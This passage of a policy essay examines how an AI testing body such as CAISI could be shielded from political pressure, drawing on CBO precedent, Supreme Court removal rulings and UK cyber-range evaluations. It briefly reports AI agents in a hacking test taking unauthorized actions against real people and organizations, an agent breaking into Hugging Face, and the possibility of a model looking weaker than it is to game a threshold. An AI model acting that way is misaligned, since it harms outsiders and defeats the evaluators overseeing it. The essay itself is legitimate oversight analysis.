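Something similar happened in 2026, after both agencies had angered the White House. In May, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would give CBO its full $76.3 million request and cut GAO from $811.9 million to $611.9 million. The committee's Republicans had tried to cut GAO nearly in half the year before, according to Roll Call's *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts* (2025), but its 2026 funding stayed flat. In November, Senate Republicans proposed raising GAO's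 funding to $860 million (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). Temporary funding for both agencies runs out on December 11.

The House committee may have treated CBO better than GAO because members need CBO's estimates. But GAO had accused the administration of breaking the law and could sue it, and the same House bill would stop GAO from suing over withheld money without Congress's permission. GAO is also more than ten times CBO's size, so a committee looking for $200 million in savings couldn't have found that much at CBO.

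## Who could appoint and remove the head of an AI testing body

CBO's best legal protection is that the president has no part in choosing or dismissing its director. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has no similar protection. It lost two directors between April and July 2026, and by November the White House had reportedly asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Congress could change CAISI's position, but two Supreme Court rulings together make it hard to both shield a testing body from the president and give it power over AI companies.

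### CAISI in 2026

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. It has no founding statute. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new name and a more commercial focus for it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). A commerce secretary could presumably close it by announcement too.

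CAISI has little money. For fiscal 2026, congressional negotiators told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, with "up to" $10 million of new work going through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. Commerce could give CAISI less than $10 million and still follow the instruction. The full $10 million would be less than a seventh of CBO's budget. It would also be about an eighth of what CAISI's British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

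In April 2026, Commerce chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but reversed the decision almost immediately. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through onboarding, and that a Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote in a letter to Lutnick that the administration had ousted Burns four days into the job, and that many people blamed its hostility toward Anthropic. A test result is very unlikely to have been the reason, because Burns didn't have the job long enough to produce one.

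His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Khanna's letter cites press reports that the White House had pushed Fall out too. Arvind Raman, the presidentially appointed director of NIST, then took over as acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent director in early November. At CBO, by contrast, a deputy chosen by the previous director takes over during a vacancy.

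Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working at CAISI, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the request. Because the arrangement is informal, outsiders can't easily tell whether that office sees test results early or can hold them back. Critics told the Associated Press they feared the arrangement could lead CAISI to alter or mute its findings to suit the AI industry.

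The White House probably had a good deal of control already. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked about reports that someone had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Budd (2026) addressed his letter to the national cyber director and the head of the White House science office, not to the commerce secretary, which suggests he thought the decision lay with the White House.

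### The case for being close to the president

Some people think, with decent reason, that working closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI can't order a company to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated versions of the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies have more reason to cooperate with testers if the president's staff care about the results. The testers' findings also do little good unless someone with power acts on them.

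There is some evidence for the part about money. The administration's plan for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), even though it would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. But NIST presented this plan in June, months before the news about reporting to the White House. The plan suggests that an administration's interest can bring money, but not that CAISI needs a White House supervisor to get it. House members also asked for "full resourcing" of NIST's AI work in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), and OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

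Evidence of influence is harder to find. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The order gave this work to a small group of national security officials, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced another body, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). CAISI could become the new body's technical staff or end up with less to do.

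The UK AI Security Institute is part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute has no regulatory powers, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that it has more influence across government than CAISI. The article also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have credited the institute, but not CAISI, with finding vulnerabilities in recent models.

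Being close to power can help a testing body, as CBO's history partly shows. CBO has had powerful patrons in the Budget Committees, and a Republican chairman saved Alice Rivlin's job in 1981. But those committees have members from both parties, so a chairman who pressured CBO would risk the other party finding out. A White House office has nobody whose job is to object. If CAISI permanently reported to one, it would be in much the same position as OMB, which has plenty of influence, but Congress created CBO to check OMB's figures.

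### When the president must be able to dismiss

Congress used to protect many officials by letting the president dismiss them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse them of neglecting their duties.

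Slaughter sued and lost in the Supreme Court, six votes to three, on June 29, 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that no president can carry out the laws alone, so subordinates use that power on the president's behalf. Voters can hold the president responsible for what those subordinates do only if the president can dismiss them. The FTC clearly used executive power, because it wrote binding rules, judged cases itself and sued companies in federal court. The Court therefore struck down the commissioners' protection from removal and overruled whatever was left of the 1935 decision.

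Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Constitution contains no general rule about dismissing officials and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice. She also asked what would happen to lower-ranking officials and civil servants who use some executive power.

Whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials from dismissal matters for CAISI, whose director ranks well below a department head. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court didn't directly address "inferior officers," who work under a more senior official. Older rulings let Congress limit the dismissal of some of them, particularly those with narrow duties and no authority over policy. A CAISI director appointed by the commerce secretary only to test models and report the results would be a fairly good candidate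 for this protection. But Congress would be taking a risk, because the courts might read *Slaughter* to forbid it.

The Court did uphold protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*. The Court relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition," which goes back to the national banks of the early republic, so an AI testing body couldn't make the same argument.

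Even a valid protection against removal might not keep a director in office during a lawsuit. Slaughter's case took about fifteen months from her firing to the final ruling. A trial judge ordered the government to reinstate her, but the Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered the case. AI companies release new frontier models every few months, so several could come out while a dismissed CAISI director waited for a decision.

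### When Congress must not be able to dismiss

Congress could try to prevent the president from dismissing the testing body's head by keeping that power for itself, as it does with CBO's director. The Supreme Court's decision in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) restricts what an official whom Congress can dismiss may do, and CBO had a role in the arrangement challenged in that case.

A 1985 law set a maximum deficit for each of the next several years. If the deficit looked likely to be too large, CBO and OMB each had to estimate it and calculate spending cuts, program by program. They sent a joint report to the comptroller general, who reviewed it and sent his own report to the president. The president then had to order the cuts in that report. Mike Synar, an Oklahoma Democrat who had voted against the law, sued within hours of its signing.

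Chief Justice Warren Burger rejected the argument by the law's defenders that the comptroller general's task was basically mechanical because he only had to prepare a report. Burger reasoned that the comptroller general was executing the law, since he had to interpret it and make judgments about facts, and the president had to follow his report "without the slightest variation." Congress could dismiss the comptroller general by joint resolution, and the Court held that Congress can't keep such a power over anyone who executes the law and can remove them only by impeachment.

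The defenders also argued that comptrollers general were independent in practice. The Court replied that an official will want to please whoever can dismiss him, even if that power is never used. CBO's record suggests this is too pessimistic, at least for an office that only gives advice. Congress can dismiss CBO's directors, yet they have repeatedly published estimates that congressional majorities hated.

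CBO could continue to advise Congress after *Bowsher*, because advising isn't executing the law. The 1985 law included a fallback in case the courts struck down the comptroller general's role. Under it, the joint report from CBO and OMB would go to a special committee of Congress, both chambers would vote on it, and the cuts would take effect only if the president signed the result. So Congress can lawfully attach consequences to findings from an office it controls, but it needs a new law each time.

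### Is a test report an executive act?

Neither ruling involved a body that only measures and reports the results. In *Slaughter*, Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, but may not "foist those agencies upon the President." He cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case in which the Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature," which can simply help Congress legislate. That distinction seems to favor a testing body, although earlier in the opinion Roberts called investigative powers "quintessentially executive."

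These passages can probably be reconciled by asking whom an investigation serves and whether it forces anyone to do anything. This can be illustrated with three possible laws for a body that tests whether AI models can break into well-defended computer networks.

- Developers lend their models voluntarily, and the body reports its findings to Congress. This is close to what CBO does, and it probably isn't executive power.
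- The body can order a developer to hand over a model, and can fine it for refusing. Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties," so this almost certainly counts.
- The body only writes reports, but the law bans the release of any model that it rates as too dangerous. The testers would be doing the same work as under the first law. Under *Bowsher*, though, it would probably count as executive power, because their judgment would decide what a company may do.

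Under the first law, Congress could appoint and dismiss the head of the testing body. Under the other two, Congress couldn't keep the power to dismiss the head, and that power would probably have to go to the president.

In June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an evaluation of an alleged vulnerability. Anthropic found the order so complicated that it suspended access for everyone, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. If a report from an office of Congress had triggered that order automatically, the company could have challenged it on the same grounds used against the 1985 spending cuts. The order would not have conflicted with *Bowsher* if executive officials had read the report and made their own decision.

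CBO mostly avoids this problem because its scores take effect through Congress's rules about its own votes. A point of order can stop a bill without anyone executing a law. A testing body in Congress couldn't work the same way, because AI companies don't need a congressional vote to release a model.

### Four places to put the testers

The table compares CAISI's present position with three alternatives.

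| Placement | Who appoints the head | Who can dismiss the head | What the body can compel | How it gets models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI as it is | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, under the president's direction | Nothing | Voluntary agreements |
| CAISI written into law | Commerce secretary, or the president with Senate confirmation, if Congress prefers | Commerce secretary or the president, depending on who appoints; strong protection is unlikely to survive in court | Whatever Congress allows | Voluntary agreements, unless Congress requires access |
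| An office of Congress | Congressional leaders, on CBO's pattern | Congress | Nothing by itself, though committees can issue subpoenas | Voluntary agreements, a subpoena, or a law that the executive branch enforces |
| Federally funded research centers | The university or nonprofit that runs the center | The same organization, though the government controls the funding | Nothing | Through the agency that hires it |

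The main proposal to write CAISI into law is a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put their names to on June 2. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is more than 250 pages long, with CAISI near the start. The Cato Institute expected them to split it into several bills when they formally introduced it. Any version that this Congress doesn't pass will expire in early January, and supporters would have to start again.

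According to Cato's summary, the draft would give CAISI $100 million a year, about ten times its current budget. CAISI would test models' abilities, check companies' safety claims, and brief Congress on the serious risks and incidents that companies report. A commerce secretary couldn't abolish CAISI once Congress had written it into law, but the provisions would end after three years unless Congress renewed them. A company or a president who disliked CAISI's findings could therefore get rid of it by persuading enough members not to renew them.

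The draft would also make CAISI partly a regulator. AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire outside auditors, who could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. CAISI would license the auditors and write the rules for them. Cato worries that industry could capture the licensing system, but it also thinks outside auditors would make it harder for the government to use unfounded safety claims against companies it dislikes. The concern about unfounded claims is reasonable, since candid testing can also show that a model is safer than officials say.

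Under *Slaughter*, writing binding rules is executive power, so the case for protecting CAISI's director from removal would be weak if CAISI licensed auditors. Congress could strengthen that case by leaving licensing to the commerce secretary and giving the tests to a separate unit with no authority over anyone. Even then, *Slaughter* would leave doubt about whether Congress could protect an official in the executive branch from removal.

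Senate confirmation is the legally safer option, and it would let senators reject an obviously partisan candidate. It wouldn't protect a good director from being fired, as Erika McEntarfer's removal from the Bureau of Labor Statistics showed. Confirmation also takes time, and CAISI has already spent months under an acting head.

The Congressional Research Service suggests other options for agencies led by several members, such as requiring a supermajority before they act. On a board where the president's party has a bare majority, that would give the other party a veto. If a testing body's board needed a supermajority to publish a report, either party could block unfavorable findings. Requiring a supermajority only to withhold a report would protect the testers, because neither party could suppress their findings alone.

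An office of Congress would give the president much less say over who runs the testing body. The options in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* include reviving the Office of Technology Assessment and expanding GAO's science and technology team, which has grown from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100. Both would give Congress people who study AI and explain it to members. Testing frontier models is a different job that requires access to models before release, a lot of computing power, and engineers whom AI companies are also trying to hire. Zach Graves, who has argued for bringing the old office back, estimates that an equivalent would now cost close to $100 million a year, more than twice the old office's budget after adjusting for inflation. Britain has exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits to attract staff, and Congress would probably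 need to make a similar exception.

Getting access to the models would be the hardest part. CBO has a legal right to data from executive agencies, but AI models belong to private companies. A congressional committee could subpoena a company, though the model could easily be released before a fight over the subpoena ended. Congress could instead require developers by law to give its testers access, and leave the Justice Department to sue any company that refuses. This would keep lawsuits in the executive branch, where the Supreme Court says they belong, but a president who disliked the testers could weaken them by not suing. Companies might also worry about security, especially since hackers broke into CBO's systems in 2025.

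A president would have to sign the law creating such an office, unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to override a veto. Congress might find it easier to start with a small testing team at GAO, but the team's independence would then depend partly on who becomes the next comptroller general.

Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects that the June executive order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for dangerous hacking ability and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to those models before sharing them with selected partners. Liu wants the Defense Department to bring in outside assessors from federally funded research centers, which universities and nonprofits run mainly for government agencies. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie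 Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Government agencies would still make the final decisions.

This is probably the quickest way to get a second opinion, since the centers already have contracts with the Defense Department. The president couldn't directly fire the head of Lincoln Laboratory, who works for MIT. The centers also wouldn't depend on money from the companies they assess, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. But that restriction makes them more dependent on the government. A center whose findings embarrassed the Defense Department could keep its director and still lose its next assignment, and it would have few other customers to replace the money.

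## What an AI testing body could say and publish

Nobody in the executive branch can stop CBO from publishing an estimate. But in June 2026, Trump administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, and even a director who couldn't be fired would have had to obey. An AI testing body could copy much of what makes CBO's findings hard to suppress, but it would need to adapt some of it, because publishing an AI test result can be dangerous in a way that publishing a cost estimate isn't.

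### The halt to CAISI's reports

About a week after President Trump signed his June 2 executive order on AI, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. CAISI could keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's story.

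The reported reason was a growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to attack computer networks or develop biological weapons. The concern is reasonable, because readers of a detailed report on a biology test could learn which dangerous questions a model answers well. But the instruction covered CAISI's public reports on models in general, including any that could have left out the dangerous details.

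Rivalry may also have played a part. Some officials thought the order gave work that CAISI was already doing to a new group, and the Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. No public evidence links the halt to a particular finding.

CAISI had published evaluations, including one of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as Axios noted in the spring. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The reports still hadn't resumed in early November, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News published. The story contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers run crash tests and publish the data. The comparison is a bit unfair to the White House, because AI test results could help someone do harm in a way that crash data can't.

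### A framework that outsiders can't read

Under the June order, Executive Order 14409, both the benchmarks (standard sets of tests) for hacking ability and the threshold a model must cross are secret, according to The Next Web. The order rules out mandatory licensing. It also requires nondisclosure protections for models that developers submit, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Depending on their wording, these protections could limit what testers say even if the halt ended.

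The White House finished the detailed rules, which it calls a voluntary framework, by its deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House then presented the final version to a wider group of companies but didn't let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either the abilities or the risks.

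The order doesn't require the White House to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House hadn't published it by September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued. On October 30, the government told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. The records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

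CBO is more open because Congress requires it to produce estimates and it gives them to both parties. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't explain this openness, since CBO is exempt from it. A testing body would similarly need a duty to publish, because the public's right to request documents has so far produced nothing.

Secrecy is easier to defend for the tests than for the rules about which models the government will test. If a secret threshold leaked, a developer could game it, perhaps by making a model look weaker than it is. But officials could, without revealing any test, publish who reviews a model, how long the reviewers have, and what the developer must hand over.

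### Britain kept publishing

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation and tests for some of the same dangers, but it still publishes results on named models. In April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks without help. In July it published a comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the leading closed ones. On December 1 it published results for two OpenAI models on its hardest hacking test.

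Britain's example shows that a government can publish useful findings about dangerous abilities, though a minister could presumably still give the institute a similar order.

### The Zero Energy report

The December report is a good example of a published finding because it includes results, limits and a statement that comes close to advice. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers build for a model to attack. This range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The institute spent five months building and securing it, with help from a security firm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organizations on computer security, reviewed the design.

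Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted weakness for a model to find. The models got a goal and no human help. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
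| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The main statements about the test fall into different categories.

| Statement | Type |
|---|---|
| Both Astra models took control of the network in every completed run | Finding |
| The models carried out original security research, which the institute hadn't seen in its ranges before | Finding, with some interpretation |
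| The testers switched off the models' safeguards against hacking | Limit |
| No security team was watching the network or responding | Limit |
| A setup error gave the models more internal access than the testers intended | Limit |
| The results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models | Close to a recommendation |
| Organizations should reassess their cyber risk | Recommendation, from the NCSC |

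The number of runs lets readers judge how much luck could have contributed. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78 percent, it would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). So the result is strong evidence that the model usually beats this network, but not that it always does.

Because the safeguards were off, the test shows what the models can do if somebody gets around their protections, but it shows little about what an ordinary customer could do. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes this point in its introduction. The test also had no defenders, so it can't show whether the models would have escaped notice on a real network.

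The setup error is the most awkward limitation because it makes the result look stronger than it should. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Zorz (2026) lists several more limits in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Its software lacked the latest security updates, and the testers had turned off a standard Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. The institute also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

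Other limits may instead cause the tests to understate what a model can do. The institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling," because better tools, more money or a human guide could improve a model's performance. It also said GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

Publishing the limits didn't stop people from simplifying the result. Several headlines, including Constantin's, used the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long. CBO had the same problem when opponents of a higher minimum wage quoted the top of its range for job losses. Testers can reduce the problem by leading with the typical result, but they can't prevent it.

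The report is only modest evidence that the institute will publish unwelcome findings, because OpenAI had already given both models its highest danger rating. A harder test would be a model that the institute considered much more dangerous than its developer did.

### Reporting a danger without giving advice

CBO's rule against policy recommendations would suit an AI testing body fairly well. The body could report, for example, that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a hardened test network in 12 of 12 runs. It would not add that OpenAI should delay the model, because a developer could dismiss that recommendation as politics without disputing the test.

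Britain kept the finding and the advice partly separate. The institute reported what the models did, and on the same day the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC told organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates faster, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The separation wasn't complete, because the NCSC had also reviewed the test's design, but a company could still reject the advice without attacking the institute.

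The institute's support for OpenAI's "Critical" rating is harder to classify. OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical." According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*, a model can qualify by independently developing working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or by planning and carrying out a complete attack on a tough target from only a high-level goal. The institute said its results showed the second ability.

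This resembles CBO telling a committee that a bill exceeds its spending limit. But CBO is comparing two dollar amounts, whereas here somebody has to decide whether a simulated network with no defenders and a setup error counts as a tough target. The rating also has consequences, since OpenAI says a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development and before release.

Setting a danger threshold also requires deciding how much risk the public should bear. Suppose the government wanted extra safeguards for any model that could take over a certain kind of network in at least half of its runs, for less than $1,000 a run. Testers could report whether a model met that threshold without giving an opinion on where it should be set. Whoever chose half instead of a tenth, or $1,000 instead of $10,000, would have made a policy judgment.

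Elected officials, or a department that answers to them, should therefore set the threshold, and the testers should measure models against it. The June order instead lets the director of the National Security Agency do both. This allows the people who understand the tests to change the threshold quickly when models improve, but outsiders can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the threshold moved.

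Even if somebody else set the threshold, the testers wouldn't be completely neutral, because their choice of tests would still influence policy. CBO has a similar influence when it estimates costs and leaves out most benefits. The order's classified benchmarks cover hacking, but officials also gave biological weapons as a reason for stopping CAISI's reports. If a testing body published only on hacking, people might think other dangers were smaller when nobody had measured them.

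Testers could also make conditional statements, as CBO does. They could write that a model's safeguards would have to stop certain kinds of requests to keep the risk below the government's threshold, and leave the developer and officials to decide what to do. If testers find an urgent problem, such as a flaw that criminals could exploit immediately, they should tell the affected company at once, even under a rule against recommendations.

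### Public methods and secret questions

CBO has released code and data for some of its models, but a testing body can't do the same with its test questions, because AI models learn from public text. Suppose a model solves 40 of the 100 tasks on a test. If the testers publish the answers and the next model learns the answers to 30 tasks that the old one couldn't solve, it could score 70. It might still solve only 40 of 100 new tasks like them.

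In July 2026, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, announced an evaluation platform that will use "exclusive data" to grade models (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping test data private should make it harder for developers to train for the test, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes, such as a badly worded question or a wrong answer key.

A testing body could keep the questions secret and publish almost everything else that readers need to interpret a score. That would include the model version, the number of attempts, the time and money available for each, the scoring method, and which safeguards were on. It could also publish a few sample questions that it no longer uses. Outside reviewers could check the secret material under a confidentiality agreement, as the NCSC did for Zero Energy, and then say publicly whether they found any problems.

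The security company Irregular did roughly this in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which gives success rates but leaves out the technical details of unfixed flaws.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 percent | 63 percent |
| Medium | 15 percent | 30 percent |
| Hard | 17 percent | 39 percent |
| Elite | 0 percent | 0 percent |

Even without seeing the tasks, a reader can notice that both models did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The labels may not match which tasks are difficult for AI models, or there may have been too few tasks to tell. Publishing only an average would have hidden that difference.

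Testers have fewer settled methods than budget analysts do. The UK's AI Security Institute admits it can't say precisely how much harder the Zero Energy range is than the one Mythos Preview completed in April. Scores also depend heavily on how much work a model is allowed to do. In April the institute let each run use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and expected the model to do better with a higher limit.

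CBO had an easier start because it could take many of its conventions from budget laws and congressional rules. AI testers would have to agree on their own conventions, and one of the most important would concern safeguards. Results with safeguards on and off are both valid, but they have different uses. Testing with safeguards off helps show what would happen if someone stole the model or got around its protections, while testing with them on is more useful for judging what customers can do.

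Testers could publish results both with and without safeguards, as CBO did with the two baselines for the 2025 tax bill. If a model succeeded in 12 of 12 runs with safeguards off and 1 of 12 with them on, a developer would advertise the lower figure and a critic would quote the higher one, but everyone would have both.

### From private drafts to a public report

Seeing a draft before the public does lets a developer correct factual mistakes, remove trade secrets, and fix dangerous flaws. CBO similarly gives committees preliminary figures in private so that they can improve their bills.

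A developer may try to bargain over the conclusions. A testing body could limit this by giving developers a fixed period to comment, changing the report only to correct errors or protect security and trade secrets, and recording any disagreement in the final version. It could then release the report to everyone at the same time. It could also adapt CBO's rule on withdrawn requests by publishing its findings even if a developer withdraws a model late in the process.

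By contrast, three large developers saw a draft of the August framework before anyone else outside the government, and companies that weren't invited to the August meeting couldn't read the final version. In Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, critics warned that the government might be deciding who gets a head start. Asking the companies with the most advanced models for comments was sensible, but it doesn't explain why their competitors couldn't see the final version.

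The order also gives selected companies, called trusted partners, early access to some models but doesn't publicly specify how a company qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists article on the order proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what a company does, such as running critical infrastructure. Published criteria would let companies check whether officials had treated them fairly and wouldn't reveal anything about the tests.

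Timing is harder to get right. OpenAI published its safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, four days after the UK institute finished testing. The institute's report came out two weeks later, so people could use the model before they could read the independent results. The delay probably did little harm, because OpenAI's document had already disclosed the Critical rating. OpenAI also told The Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access.

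A short public summary on the day of release, giving the main results and limits, would shorten the wait. The technical report could follow once the testers had checked it. Such a summary might have been difficult to produce for a test that ended only four days before launch. The White House has made such tight schedules more likely by encouraging companies to share models that are close to release instead of early versions. Testers then see something closer to what the public will use, but have less time to write up what they find.

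Some findings would need a longer delay. If a model found an unknown flaw in widely used software, the testers could immediately report that it had found a serious flaw, tell the software's maker, and withhold the details until the flaw was fixed or a deadline passed. The deadline would stop the maker from blocking publication by leaving the flaw unfixed.

A few details should probably stay secret permanently, such as a model's working instructions for making a biological weapon. The testers could still publish the type of test, the success rate if that seemed safe, and a note that they had withheld something. They could give the full version to security-cleared members of both parties on a congressional committee. Otherwise, an administration could call an embarrassing result too dangerous to publish, and nobody outside the administration could challenge that claim.

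### Checking whether past findings were right

CBO compares its forecasts with what the government later spent and collected. AI testers can do something similar only for some of their findings. A model that succeeds in a test can do that task under those conditions, but a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it too little time or poor instructions.

A testing body should therefore pay special attention to its negative findings. Each year it could list the tasks it had reported a model couldn't do, retest a sample with better tools and larger budgets, and publish how many of those findings still held. If the models succeeded at 10 of 50 retested tasks, readers would know to treat new negative findings with caution. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would be good candidates for a retest.

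Testers can also check their predictions. The UK's AI Security Institute expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did, and it has repeatedly raised its forecasts of hacking ability this year. In July, it compared open-weight models with its internal results from 2025, when those models had trailed the leading ones by 6 to 10 months. The gap had narrowed, but the institute warned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would match the newest jumps in ability. A yearly review could collect these comparisons, including the predictions that turned out wrong.

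Checking whether a finding predicted real harm is much harder. If nobody uses a model that testers called dangerous for a serious attack, the testers may have exaggerated the danger, or their warning may have led the developer to add safeguards that worked. CBO has similar difficulty knowing what the government would have spent without a particular law.

Reports of real incidents would give some evidence. The European Union's AI law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The White House framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios, even though an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

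Testing bodies also need to disclose their own accidents. In August, the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had targeted real people and organizations on the internet. This happened in 10 of the test's 122 runs. The institute counted 19 unauthorized actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running with its filters against misuse turned off. It said it had contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it.

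This disclosure is better evidence of candor than the Zero Energy report, because it embarrassed the institute as well as a developer. The institute might have had to admit the incident eventually, since it affected outsiders. Still, the institute gave exact numbers and named the models, which could help other testers avoid the same mistake.

### When a developer can withdraw

CBO has a legal right to data from federal agencies, but American AI testing has no equivalent. CAISI's agreements let it test models before and after release and do related research, but they are voluntary. A developer that dislikes a report could refuse to share its next model, or share it too late for CAISI to do much testing.

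This could affect findings even if no developer made a threat. If a testing body depends on five developers and one leaves after a harsh report, the body loses access to a fifth of the models it was created to test. Its managers would know this when they edited the next report. CBO's directors face pressure from Congress, but a committee chairman can't respond to an unfavorable score by cutting off the office's data.

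Developers also have reasons to stay in a government testing program. Testers may find flaws that the company missed, and a favorable report from a government body is more convincing than one from the company itself. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims still depend entirely on tests that companies run or on outside testers they choose. A company that left a respected government program would give up favorable government reports that its competitors could still offer.

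A testing body could discourage developers from leaving by regularly publishing a list of who had cooperated. For each major model, the list would show whether the developer had given access, how many days the testers had, whether the testers could turn off the safeguards, and whether the developer had restricted what they could publish. The body could do this without new power over companies, though the present halt might prevent CAISI from doing so.

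The list would work best if most developers took part in testing, because a refusal would then stand out. If several left together, the list would show only that the program had collapsed. Developers' cooperation matters less for open-weight models, since testers can download them after release without anyone's permission.

### A law that requires the finding

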